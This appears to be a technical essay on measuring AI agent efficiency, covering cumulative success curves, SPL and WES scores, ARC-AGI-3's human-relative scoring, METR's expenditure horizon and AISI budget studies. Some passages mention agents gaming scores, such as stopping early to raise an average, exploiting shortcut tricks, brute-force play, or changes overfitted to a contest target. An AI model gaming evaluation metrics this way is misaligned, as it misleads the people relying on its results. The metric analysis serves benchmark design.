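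Readers can also use the formula for $S$ to check published areas, some of which don't match it. AutoCodeRover's successful runs with Llama used 147,000 tokens on average. With a limit of two million tokens, its area should be about 26%, but the published figure is 17.3%. All four response-time areas are closer to the values expected for a 10-minute limit than to those for the stated 30-minute limit. AutoCodeRover's last place on tokens may therefore be a mistake, but the reversal between Agentless and SWE-agent is consistent with their average token use and processor time.

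### Partial progress and conversational turns

The same calculation works for a score that rises gradually. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives an agent several rounds to improve its work and measures the area under its score curve, once against steps and once against time. If the agent stops early, its last score carries forward to the limit. Without that rule, an agent could raise its average by stopping as soon as it had a good score. But the score changes only at the end of a round, so an improvement made early in a long round doesn't count until the round ends.

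*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) applies the area under the curve to conversations between an agent and a customer. A language model plays the customer, and another judges which sub-goals the agent has completed. The horizontal axis shows conversational turns. A single turn can include many tool calls, so it isn't a step in the sense used for A and B. The paper also defines progress per turn as the final share of sub-goals completed divided by the number of turns taken to reach it.

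The area under the curve is meant for tasks where early progress matters, such as a web search in which a good early result narrows the rest of the search. Progress per turn is meant for tasks where the order of the steps makes no difference, such as booking a flight and a hotel. Progress per turn depends only on the agent's final progress and the turn at which the agent reached it.

In one task about finding a reminder, Mistral NeMo and GPT-5 both had a progress per turn of 0.20, but the area under the curve was 0.88 for Mistral NeMo and 0.61 for GPT-5. Mistral NeMo called its tools in the first turn and then asked for clarification, while GPT-5 asked first. Acting first was harmless here, but if the tool had bought a plane ticket, most customers would probably prefer GPT-5's approach, despite its smaller area.

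A more serious problem with progress per turn is that it can rank an agent that stalls early above one that finishes the task. In one airline task, Mistral NeMo scored 0.25 and GPT-4o-mini 0.125, although their areas were 0.48 and 0.71. The figures fit a conversation in which Mistral NeMo completed half the sub-goals by turn 2 and then got no further, and one in which GPT-4o-mini completed all of them by turn 8. In that case, Mistral NeMo progressed at a faster rate but never finished what the customer asked for. C would also do well on progress per turn for the same reason.

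The area also depends on the customer. On a set of easy airline tasks, GPT-4.1 completed every sub-goal in its best attempts, both with a simulated expert customer and with a simulated novice who gave vague and incomplete instructions. But its area was 0.99 with the expert and 0.81 with the novice. The area partly measures how quickly the customer supplies the necessary information, so a fair comparison of two agents requires the same kind of customer.

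Chong and colleagues report the best area out of 20 attempts at each airline task, which hides unreliability. With the expert, GPT-4.1 completed 95% of sub-goals in an average attempt and Mistral Large completed 65%, but their best-of-20 areas were 0.99 and 0.96. Chong and colleagues also choose the best attempt separately for each measure, so an agent's area and its progress per turn may come from different conversations. A customer who gets only one conversation would learn more from the average area.

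### Comparing areas across benchmarks

In *TIDE*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest area in both BlocksWorld (75.2%) and WebShop (27.1%). These areas alone don't show how much better it was at BlocksWorld, because the environments have different limits. Most tasks need several steps even without mistakes, which keeps the area below 100%. *TIDE* suggests estimating a realistic maximum from many runs by the strongest models.

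Doerr and colleagues divide the area under the curve by the area for an ideal algorithm that succeeds at its first step. With a 20-step limit, the ideal area is 0.95, so A's score would rise from 0.57 to 0.60. This corrects for the curve's staircase shape but not for tasks that nobody could finish in one step.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses two reference points. It tests how well language models choose which experiment to do next, and rescales the area so that random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1:

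$$\text{rescaled area} = \frac{\text{area} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{best}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

A model that beats the best standard statistical method scores above 1, and a score of 0.5 means the model's area is halfway between the areas for guessing and for that method. The rescaled areas are easier to average over datasets of different difficulty. But on a dataset where the best standard method barely beats guessing, the denominator is close to zero, so a small difference in area becomes a large difference in score, and that one dataset could dominate the average.

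## Step counts compared with a human or an optimal path

An evaluator needs a reference length for each task, which is the number of steps a person takes or the number in an optimal path. Without it, the evaluator can't tell whether an agent that took nine steps wasted any, because the task might need all nine or only two.

Suppose the ten tasks attempted by A, B and C have these shortest solutions:

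| Shortest solution | A's steps | B's steps | C's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | failed |
| 7 | 7 | 17 | failed |
| 9 | 9 | 19 | failed |
| 6 | failed | failed | failed |
| 8 | failed | failed | failed |

C's successful runs averaged 2.8 steps and A's averaged 5.75, which made C look twice as fast. Part of that gap comes from three longer tasks that C didn't solve and A solved in the fewest possible steps. A's 9-step run had no unnecessary steps, while each of its 4-step runs took twice as many steps as necessary.

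Adding up raw steps also lets the longest tasks dominate the total. In one puzzle game in *ARC-AGI-3*, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. A player who is 10% less efficient on level 6 uses about five extra actions, more than level 1 requires in total.

### Success weighted by Path Length

The best-known correction comes from robotics. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a measure called Success weighted by Path Length (SPL) for robots that find their way through buildings, mostly in simulation. Let $S_i$ be 1 if run $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\ell_i$ the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ the length of the path the robot took. Then

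$$\text{SPL} = \text{mean over all runs of } S_i \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

A failed run scores 0, a successful run along the shortest path scores 1, and a successful run along a path twice as long scores 0.5. The robot also has to declare that it has finished, so a run fails if the robot passes through the goal without doing so.

With steps in place of metres, A scores 0.60, C scores 0.50 and B scores 0.26. C scores 0.50 because it took the shortest path on half the tasks. An agent that solved all ten tasks in twice the minimum number of steps would also score 0.50. Anderson and colleagues make the same point with a different example.

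A robot with barely enough battery for the shortest path needs C's perfect paths, while almost anyone else would prefer the agent that always arrives. We can separate the two agents by plotting, for each level of efficiency from 0 to 1, the share of runs that succeeded with at least that efficiency. C's curve is flat at 50%. The other agent's curve is at 100% up to an efficiency of 0.5 and at zero beyond it. The area under each curve is the SPL, so SPL discards information in the same way as the area under a cumulative success curve. Anderson and colleagues suggested publishing such a plot alongside the score.

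The plot is closely related to Dolan and Moré's performance profile, but it compares agents with a fixed reference, so adding a faster competitor doesn't change an agent's score.

### Criticisms of SPL

Two years later, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) listed several known problems with SPL while still recommending it. One is that all failures score zero, so a robot that travels 30 metres and stops just short of the goal area gets the same score as one that never moves.

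They also found that SPL varies a lot from test to test. Suppose a robot's paths are always 90% efficient, but its imprecise motors leave it just inside the goal area half the time and just outside it otherwise. The runs are nearly identical, yet each scores either 0.9 or 0, and an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.045. Pass-or-fail scoring in general seems to have this problem, since the plain success rate over the same runs would have a standard error of 0.05.

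Comparing results between sets of tasks is a more serious problem, because short paths leave less room for error. A two-metre detour reduces the score to 0.5 on a two-metre path, but only to 0.91 on a 20-metre path. Similarly, an agent that always spends three steps looking around and then acts perfectly scores 0.4 on a task that needs two steps and 0.75 on one that needs nine. Dividing by a reference length therefore makes pooling fair only if waste grows in proportion to task length. Batra and colleagues advise against comparing SPL across datasets whose shortest paths differ a lot in length.

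Choosing the shortest path also requires a map. If the task is to find a chair in an unfamiliar house, the reference is the route to the nearest chair, and a robot that searches the other end of the house first gets a low score through bad luck. Anderson and colleagues expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good result in complex, unfamiliar buildings, and suggested measuring people's SPL for comparison.

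Finally, SPL ignores turning. A robot can spin on the spot before every move to get a better view, and its path is no longer for it. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, replaced distance with time:

$$\text{SCT} = S \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{C}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the time the robot took and $T$ is the shortest time a robot with its speed and turning ability could have taken to reach the goal. The fastest route is often not the shortest, because a robot that can turn while moving may save time by taking a wide curve.

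Researchers trained some simulated robots that had to stop before turning and others that could curve, all with the same top speeds. On the runs that every robot completed, the best curving robot scored 0.94 on time and 0.92 on path length. The comparable stop-and-turn robot scored 0.72 and 0.95, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders. The rankings also differed in 12 runs with a real robot in an apartment. It took 48 seconds on average when it could curve and 74 when it had to stop and turn, although the curving path was slightly longer (7.0 metres compared with 6.8).

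$T$ is much harder to calculate than a shortest path, and Yokoyama and colleagues had to write a search algorithm to approximate it. For software agents, nobody has a comparable way to calculate the fastest possible run, so the reference usually comes from people.

### Rewarding an agent for failing quickly

*OSWorld-Human* applies the same idea to agents that operate a desktop computer, with the two graduate students' shortest procedures as reference lengths. Abhyankar and colleagues define two scores. The simpler one, WES⁺, is nearly the same as SPL:

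$$\text{WES}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} r_t\,\frac{h_t}{a_t}$$

where $r_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $h_t$ is the reference length of task $t$ and $a_t$ is the number of steps the agent took. The ratio has no upper limit of 1, so an agent that finds a shortcut can score above 1 on a task.

The final score, called the Weighted Efficiency Score or WES, adds a penalty for long failures:

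$$\text{WES} = \text{WES}^+\left(1-\frac{\bar t_{fail}}{S}\right)$$

where $\bar t_{fail}$ is the average number of steps in failed runs and $S$ is the agent's step limit.

Such a penalty makes sense because a user would much rather hear after ten steps than after a hundred that an agent can't do a task. In one test, GTA1 tried to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome and failed after spending 72 of its 100 steps in loops. The worst loop alone cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes.

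But the formula does not account for how many runs failed. If A's two failures use all 20 steps, A's multiplier and score are both zero, even though it solved eight of the ten tasks. C also scores zero if its failures run to the limit, but if it gives up at step 5 whenever it fails, its multiplier is 0.75 and its score is 0.375, well above A's.

Solving another task can lower the score. Suppose one of A's failures ended at step 2 and the other at step 20. The average is 11 steps, the multiplier is 0.45 and the score is 0.27. If A then learned to solve the task it had failed at step 2, its only remaining failure would be the 20-step one, and its score would fall to zero.

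Something similar seems to have affected the published results, which are for agents that are now old:

| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | WES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 50 | 34.5% | 6.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 23.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o with screenshots and a text description of the screen | 15 | 10.9% | 8.5% |

GPT-4o solved less than a third as many tasks as Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 but has a higher WES. Unless GPT-4o often finished tasks in fewer steps than the reference length, its multiplier must have been at least 0.78, which means its failed runs ended after about three steps on average.

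Abhyankar and colleagues also conclude that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They get these figures by dividing the top agent's success rate by its WES, using single actions for the lower figure and grouped actions for the higher. Because WES includes the penalty for failures, the result isn't a ratio of steps. If the multiplier were 0.5, for example, the agent's successful runs would be about 75% efficient by the single-action count, and the excess would be much smaller than reported.

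Rewarding quick failure makes sense if the reward depends on how many steps the failures wasted in total. One fix would be to multiply $\bar t_{fail}/S$ by the share of runs that failed. A would then score 0.48, and the version of C that gives up early would score 0.44. Expected steps per success is simpler, because it already counts every step in every failed run.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores agents against people

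ARC-AGI-3 uses people who have never seen the game before as its reference, which avoids SPL's problem of comparing an explorer with someone who has a map. Its score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). ARC Prize calculates it in four stages:

1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline by the agent's number of actions and square the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many earns 0.01.
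2. Limit the score for any level to 1.15.
3. Average the levels of a game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. Uncompleted levels score 0.
4. Limit the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed.

The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is a hypothetical game with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
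|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 1.15 (reduced from 2.25) |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 4.6 = 9.1, and dividing it by the total weight of 15 gives 60.7%. If the agent had also matched the baseline on level 2, the average would have been 70.7%, but the completion limit would have reduced it to 10/15, or 66.7%.

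The weights are there because the first level is a tutorial, which an agent can sometimes pass by luck. The cap prevents a single exploit from swamping everything else. Without it, an agent that found a 2-action trick on a 20-action level would earn 100 times the normal score for that level. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. The text of the paper and the official rules both give 1.15.)

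Because of the cap, an agent gains nothing more once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The cap also lets an agent get a perfect score without matching human efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a perfect score as requiring this. An agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first four of five levels can take nearly 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still get 100% for the game.

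### Which human is the baseline?

The baseline for each level was originally the second-best human. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median of the players who completed the level, taking the slower of the two middle players if the number of players was even. It raised the cap from 1 to 1.15 at the same time.

One reason was luck. On at least one level, an early choice that players couldn't evaluate could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. If the baseline was close to the best run, that choice could determine a player's score. The cap changed because a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still finish below 100%.

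A median is also less sensitive to how many people were tested. Most of the public games had about ten players each, but lp85 had 54. The second-best of 54 players will usually be a good deal better than the second-best of ten, while the median should be about the same.

The new baseline is still demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. All ten players finished one public game, but only two of 14 finished another, so the baseline for that game's last level comes from the slower of those two. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% represents much better play than a typical person's.

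The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, according to ARC Prize. A baseline that allows 50% more actions multiplies an uncapped level score by 2.25, but AI systems scored so low at the time that even doubling their scores made little difference.

### Should the ratio be squared?

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions because an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half marks, which it considers too generous. It also wants to discourage brute force, which it had often seen. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner of a 2025 preview competition completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions. The agent began one game with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing.

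However, squaring makes the score harder to interpret. A score of 25% could come from an agent that completes every game with twice the human number of actions, or from one that matches people on a quarter of the games and completes none of the others. Without squaring, the two agents would score 50% and 25%, which at least ranks the agent that completes every game higher.

Squaring also favours erratic agents. If levels have equal weight, an agent that matches the baseline on half of them and takes three times as many actions on the rest scores about 56%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on every level scores 25%, although both agents average twice the baseline. Without squaring, the scores would be closer, at 67% and 50%.

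Errors in the baseline matter more too. If the ten people who tested a game happened to be slow and the baseline is 10% too high, every uncapped level score rises by 21%.

AI systems scored so low in early 2026 mainly because they failed to complete levels, not because of squaring. ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human baseline, so any level it completes earns at least 4%, or 20% without squaring. Removing the square can therefore multiply a score by five at most. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May, which would have been no more than about 2.2% without squaring.

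Squaring the ratio makes the score useful as a target, because it gives developers a strong incentive to stop their agents from guessing, but a completion rate and an unsquared ratio would describe an agent much more clearly.

### From below 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the same model had reached 100% inside NVIDIA's agent system, AVO.

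GPT-6 Astra followed in September, scoring 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning. The newest results are from 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won the separate competition, where winning programs must be open source and run offline, with 72.56%. The same team had won the preview competition with 12.58%, but the games were different.

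| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 in NVIDIA's AVO | 100% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness. In that setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level.

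In its September post, ARC Prize says that frontier models show a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that has understood how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The organisers had not expected this. In the 2025 preview, they wrote that action efficiency revealed a clear divide between people and AI, and before the full launch they still thought that an AI might need far more exploration than a person even in games it could solve. They say this remains true of brute-force methods.

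Finding that pattern required counting actions, but if it is general, measuring efficiency adds less than the organisers hoped. A plain count of completed levels would put frontier models in almost the same order, and Astra's score in the standard harness would be 62.7% rather than 100% mostly because it left some levels unfinished.

The human players also had little reason to limit their actions. They received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, and had about 20 minutes per game, so trying something quickly was often better than thinking it over. OpenAI says models aren't told how they will be scored either, but a model at maximum effort does a lot of thinking between actions. Astra used fewer actions, but that doesn't show it was faster or cheaper. Its run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

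### Comparing people and agents at the same budget

METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares people and agents in dollars. It is the highest level of spending at which an agent still does at least as well as a human with the same budget. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the scores that an agent and a human reach after spending $x$, then

$$\text{expenditure horizon} = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

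where sup means the upper limit of the set. Suppose an agent makes a program 1% faster for $500 and then finds nothing more, while human programmers need $2,500 for each 1%. The agent is ahead at $500 and at $2,000. At $2,500 the humans draw level, so the expenditure horizon is $2,500. The saving from using the agent is smaller, at $2,000, because the agent still costs $500.

A user can't just run the agent again to get another 1% improvement. METR's explanation is that agents are good at finding only certain kinds of improvement, and a second run has few of those left to find. People are slower at first but can keep finding improvements.

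METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. Since 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded that a 1% improvement takes roughly 16 hours of human work, which costs about $2,500. It based this on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each entry.

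METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and at $3,300 it and a human contributor would each have made training about 1.3% faster. These horizons are small compared with the total human effort in the contest, which METR estimates at about $250,000.

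The estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and the two models swap places in the first row. METR thinks its estimate of human effort is probably too low because it leaves out the research papers and conversations behind many of the ideas, so the true horizons may be higher.

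However, the contest's maintainer would have accepted only some of the agents' changes, which accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes were tuned so closely to the contest's target that they would be of little use elsewhere.

The test also didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out, and stronger models have appeared since.

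### Once agents are ahead at every budget

The expenditure horizon is finite only if the human curve eventually overtakes the agent's. If an agent is ahead at every budget, the metric can't distinguish it from a second agent that does the same work for half the money. ARC-AGI-3 has a similar problem because its score is capped at 100%, so it can't rank Opus 5 in AVO against GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR notes that the human cost of reaching a fixed score divided by the agent's cost remains a useful measure in such cases. If a human needs $2,500 to reach that score and two agents need $500 and $250, the ratios are 5 and 10. The ratio has no upper limit and still works when the agent is ahead everywhere. For ARC-AGI-3, the equivalent would be the number of human actions divided by the number of agent actions, with no cap or squaring.

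Comparing an agent's cost with a human's requires a result that people can reach. If agents begin to produce results that no human has achieved at any price, evaluators will have to compare agents with one another or with an optimal solution. ARC Prize has estimates of the fewest actions needed to finish its games, and using them as the baseline would leave room for scores to rise. But those estimates assume a player who already knows the rules, so a first-time player who explored sensibly would still score below 100%.

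## How budgets and feedback change the curve

A cumulative success curve depends on the test conditions as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. The curve can also change with the size of the budget, what the evaluator tells the agent about that budget, and whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong.

### Larger budgets

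Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In its June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, all using the same harness on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. The six models were released between May 2025 and March 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

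The runs could go on for much longer than usual because the token budgets were large, the harness summarised the earlier parts of a conversation once it passed 130,000 tokens, and a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
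| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The usual budgets come from published evaluations. For the two software benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues had to convert limits on time or turns into tokens, and they used the top of the range they found.

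The average gains are not directly comparable because the budget rose by only 37% for Terminal-Bench but 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew. The unadjusted gains are sizable only on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but after the adjustment Terminal-Bench looks much more like FrontierMath than like SWE-Bench Pro.

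The choice of starting point also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience. It reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement came below the budgets that McFadyen and colleagues treat as usual.

The two large averages are uncertain. On FrontierMath, a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems out of 12, and on both benchmarks the spread in gains between models is nearly as large as the average gain.

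McFadyen and colleagues also reused two earlier AISI data sets on hacking, with five runs per task. One has 71 short challenges that ten models attempted with up to 50 million tokens. The other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which five models attempted with up to 100 million tokens. AISI had already found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets on hacking tasks.

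A fixed budget affects long tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, and that an hour-long task takes millions. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget can change how fast the field seems to be improving. AISI estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

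A small budget doesn't always hide progress, though. If B were an older agent and A its successor, a 10-step test would show an improvement of 60 percentage points and a 20-step test would show none. The effect of a small budget depends on whether the newer agent solves more tasks or solves the same ones sooner.

### Testing whether a curve has levelled off

If a curve is still rising when the budget ends, the final success rate is only a lower bound on what the agent could do with more. McFadyen and colleagues test for this by comparing the success rate at the full budget with the rate at half of it:

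$$g = \frac{P(t_{max}) - P(t_{max}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

$g$ is the number of percentage points the agent would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at the same rate. The curve counts as having reached a plateau when $g$ is below 1. A gained nothing between steps 10 and 20, so it meets this criterion. B gained 60 points over the same steps, which gives $g = 199$. $g$ describes the slope at the end of the curve and can't serve as a forecast, because no success rate can rise by 199 points.

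Since $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.3, the threshold equals a gain of about 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. With five runs per task, two late successes are enough for a curve to count as "still rising" on the 86 Terminal-Bench tasks, and one is enough on the 12 FrontierMath problems.

By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at ten million tokens, as were all ten on the short hacking challenges. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, the oldest at a low score and the newest after completing most of the attack.

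A plateau can also come from the rules of the test, such as the one that ended a run when the agent repeated its answers. This rule ended 92% of the runs without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and all of them on HealthBench. A larger token budget could not have helped those runs. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat weak gains as a result of their procedure, and a different harness might change that result. An agent stuck in a loop can also flatten a curve.

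AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether adding tokens still lets a model solve new tasks. Whether short, low-budget runs can predict the results of high-budget ones is still an open question.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves tasks that its predecessor never solved, needs fewer tokens, or succeeds in a larger share of its runs on the same tasks. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. A task is within a model's reach if at least two runs solve it, so a single lucky success doesn't count. For tasks within reach, efficiency is the number of output tokens (the text the model writes) that a successful run needs, and reliability is the share of runs that succeed.

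They fitted trends across release dates for each benchmark, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Converted into percentages, the trends give these differences between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per success | Tokens per success, tasks within every model's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking challenges | +49 points | +22 points | −75% | −60% (27 of 71 tasks) |
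| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% | −39% (50 of 86) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% | −22% (71 of 100) |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change | too few tasks (4 of 12) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change | no clear change (39 of 100) |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% | −37% (22 of 100) |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models gained mainly in reach and reliability. The table supports the claim that these gains were more consistent than the gains in efficiency, but not that they were larger, because there is no obvious way to compare a 22-point gain in reliability with a 75% reduction in tokens. On the hacking challenges, that reduction is a substantial part of the progress.

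Reach and reliability also overlap. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each run. Its chance of at least two successes in five runs is 26%. If a newer model has a 60% chance per run, this rises to 91%. The newer model will probably be credited with greater reach, even though the older one could already solve the task sometimes.

Newer models do better on average, but according to AISI they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

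Like any average over successful runs, the efficiency figures make a model look slower when it solves harder tasks. A newer model's average can rise even if the model is faster on every task the older one could do.

To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the calculation using only tasks within every model's reach (last column of the table). The saving shrank on the hacking challenges and HealthBench and grew slightly on the two software benchmarks, but it didn't disappear on any benchmark. So the different mix of tasks doesn't explain the uneven efficiency gains.

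Like any comparison on shared tasks, the check leaves out the hard ones. Newer models could be much more efficient on easy tasks and no better on the hardest ones that two neighbouring generations share. McFadyen and colleagues looked at whether the savings depended on difficulty, but the results varied too much with the choice of tasks to be useful.

### When the agent can't tell that it has succeeded

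In half of the runs, the model received only the message "Your answer has been saved" after each submission. In the other half, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which awards partial marks, it was given its score instead. In both halves, the curves counted a run as successful from its first correct answer onward.

This is how much the success rate rose between the first answer and the last:

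| Benchmark | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 points | 9.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 points | 12.7 points |
| HealthBench | 15.7 points | 12.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 12.4 points | 8.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 points | 5.3 points |

On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first answers were correct in both conditions, as expected before any feedback. Further answers raised the success rate to about 50% with feedback and 33% without. Only this difference and the one on SWE-Bench Pro were statistically significant.

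Feedback probably helps because learning that an answer is wrong gives a model a reason to try another instead of settling on the first and repeating it. Some of the improvement may also come from eliminating wrong answers one by one. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't work through the options, but models can still try possible answers in turn to some extent when the answer is a small whole number.

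With feedback, successful runs on Humanity's Last Exam took more answers on average to reach a correct one, probably because feedback added late successes that would otherwise have been failures. Someone who looked only at successful runs might conclude that feedback had hurt the models' performance.

Without feedback, the curve shows when the agent first produced a correct answer, but only the evaluator knows when that happened. The agent may continue long afterwards, and its user pays for the extra steps. Suppose neither A nor B can tell when it has succeeded, and both always use all 20 steps. Their curves stay the same, with A well ahead. But each agent now uses 200 steps for eight successes, or 25 steps per success, instead of 10.75 for A and 17.9 for B. A's speed doesn't help a user who can't tell when the work is done.

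A curve with feedback is a fair description of real use if the user has an independent check the agent can consult, such as a program that verifies proofs. McFadyen and colleagues consider such a curve less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Software is somewhere in between. Most projects have tests, but an agent in ordinary use doesn't have access to the hidden tests that decide its benchmark score, so passing the project's own tests is weaker evidence of success.

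### Can a long run stand in for a short one?

So far, we have assumed that an agent would take the same first ten steps under a 10-step limit as under a 20-step one.

Let $P_b(t)$ be the share of runs that have succeeded by step $t$ when the budget is $b$. Reading a 20-step curve at step 10 gives $P_{20}(10)$, while a real 10-step test gives $P_{10}(10)$. For B, $P_{20}(10)$ is 20%. If B were told it had only ten steps, it might read fewer files before editing and skip its usual checks, and $P_{10}(10)$ might be 50%. It might also rush and break something, and $P_{10}(10)$ might be 10%.

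The two values are equal, apart from chance, if the agent's choices depend only on what has happened so far. METR states this condition in its note on capability metrics and adds that agents should ideally know both their budget and how the evaluator will score them. A person plans differently with a week to finish a job than with a day, but METR says it's unclear how large this effect is for agents.

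If the agent doesn't know the step limit, it can't plan around it, so the beginning of a long run is a good substitute for a short run, provided the harness behaves the same way under both limits. If the harness submits unfinished work when the budget runs out, a correct but unsubmitted repair at step 10 could count as a success under a 10-step limit, but the curve from 20-step runs wouldn't show that success at step 10.

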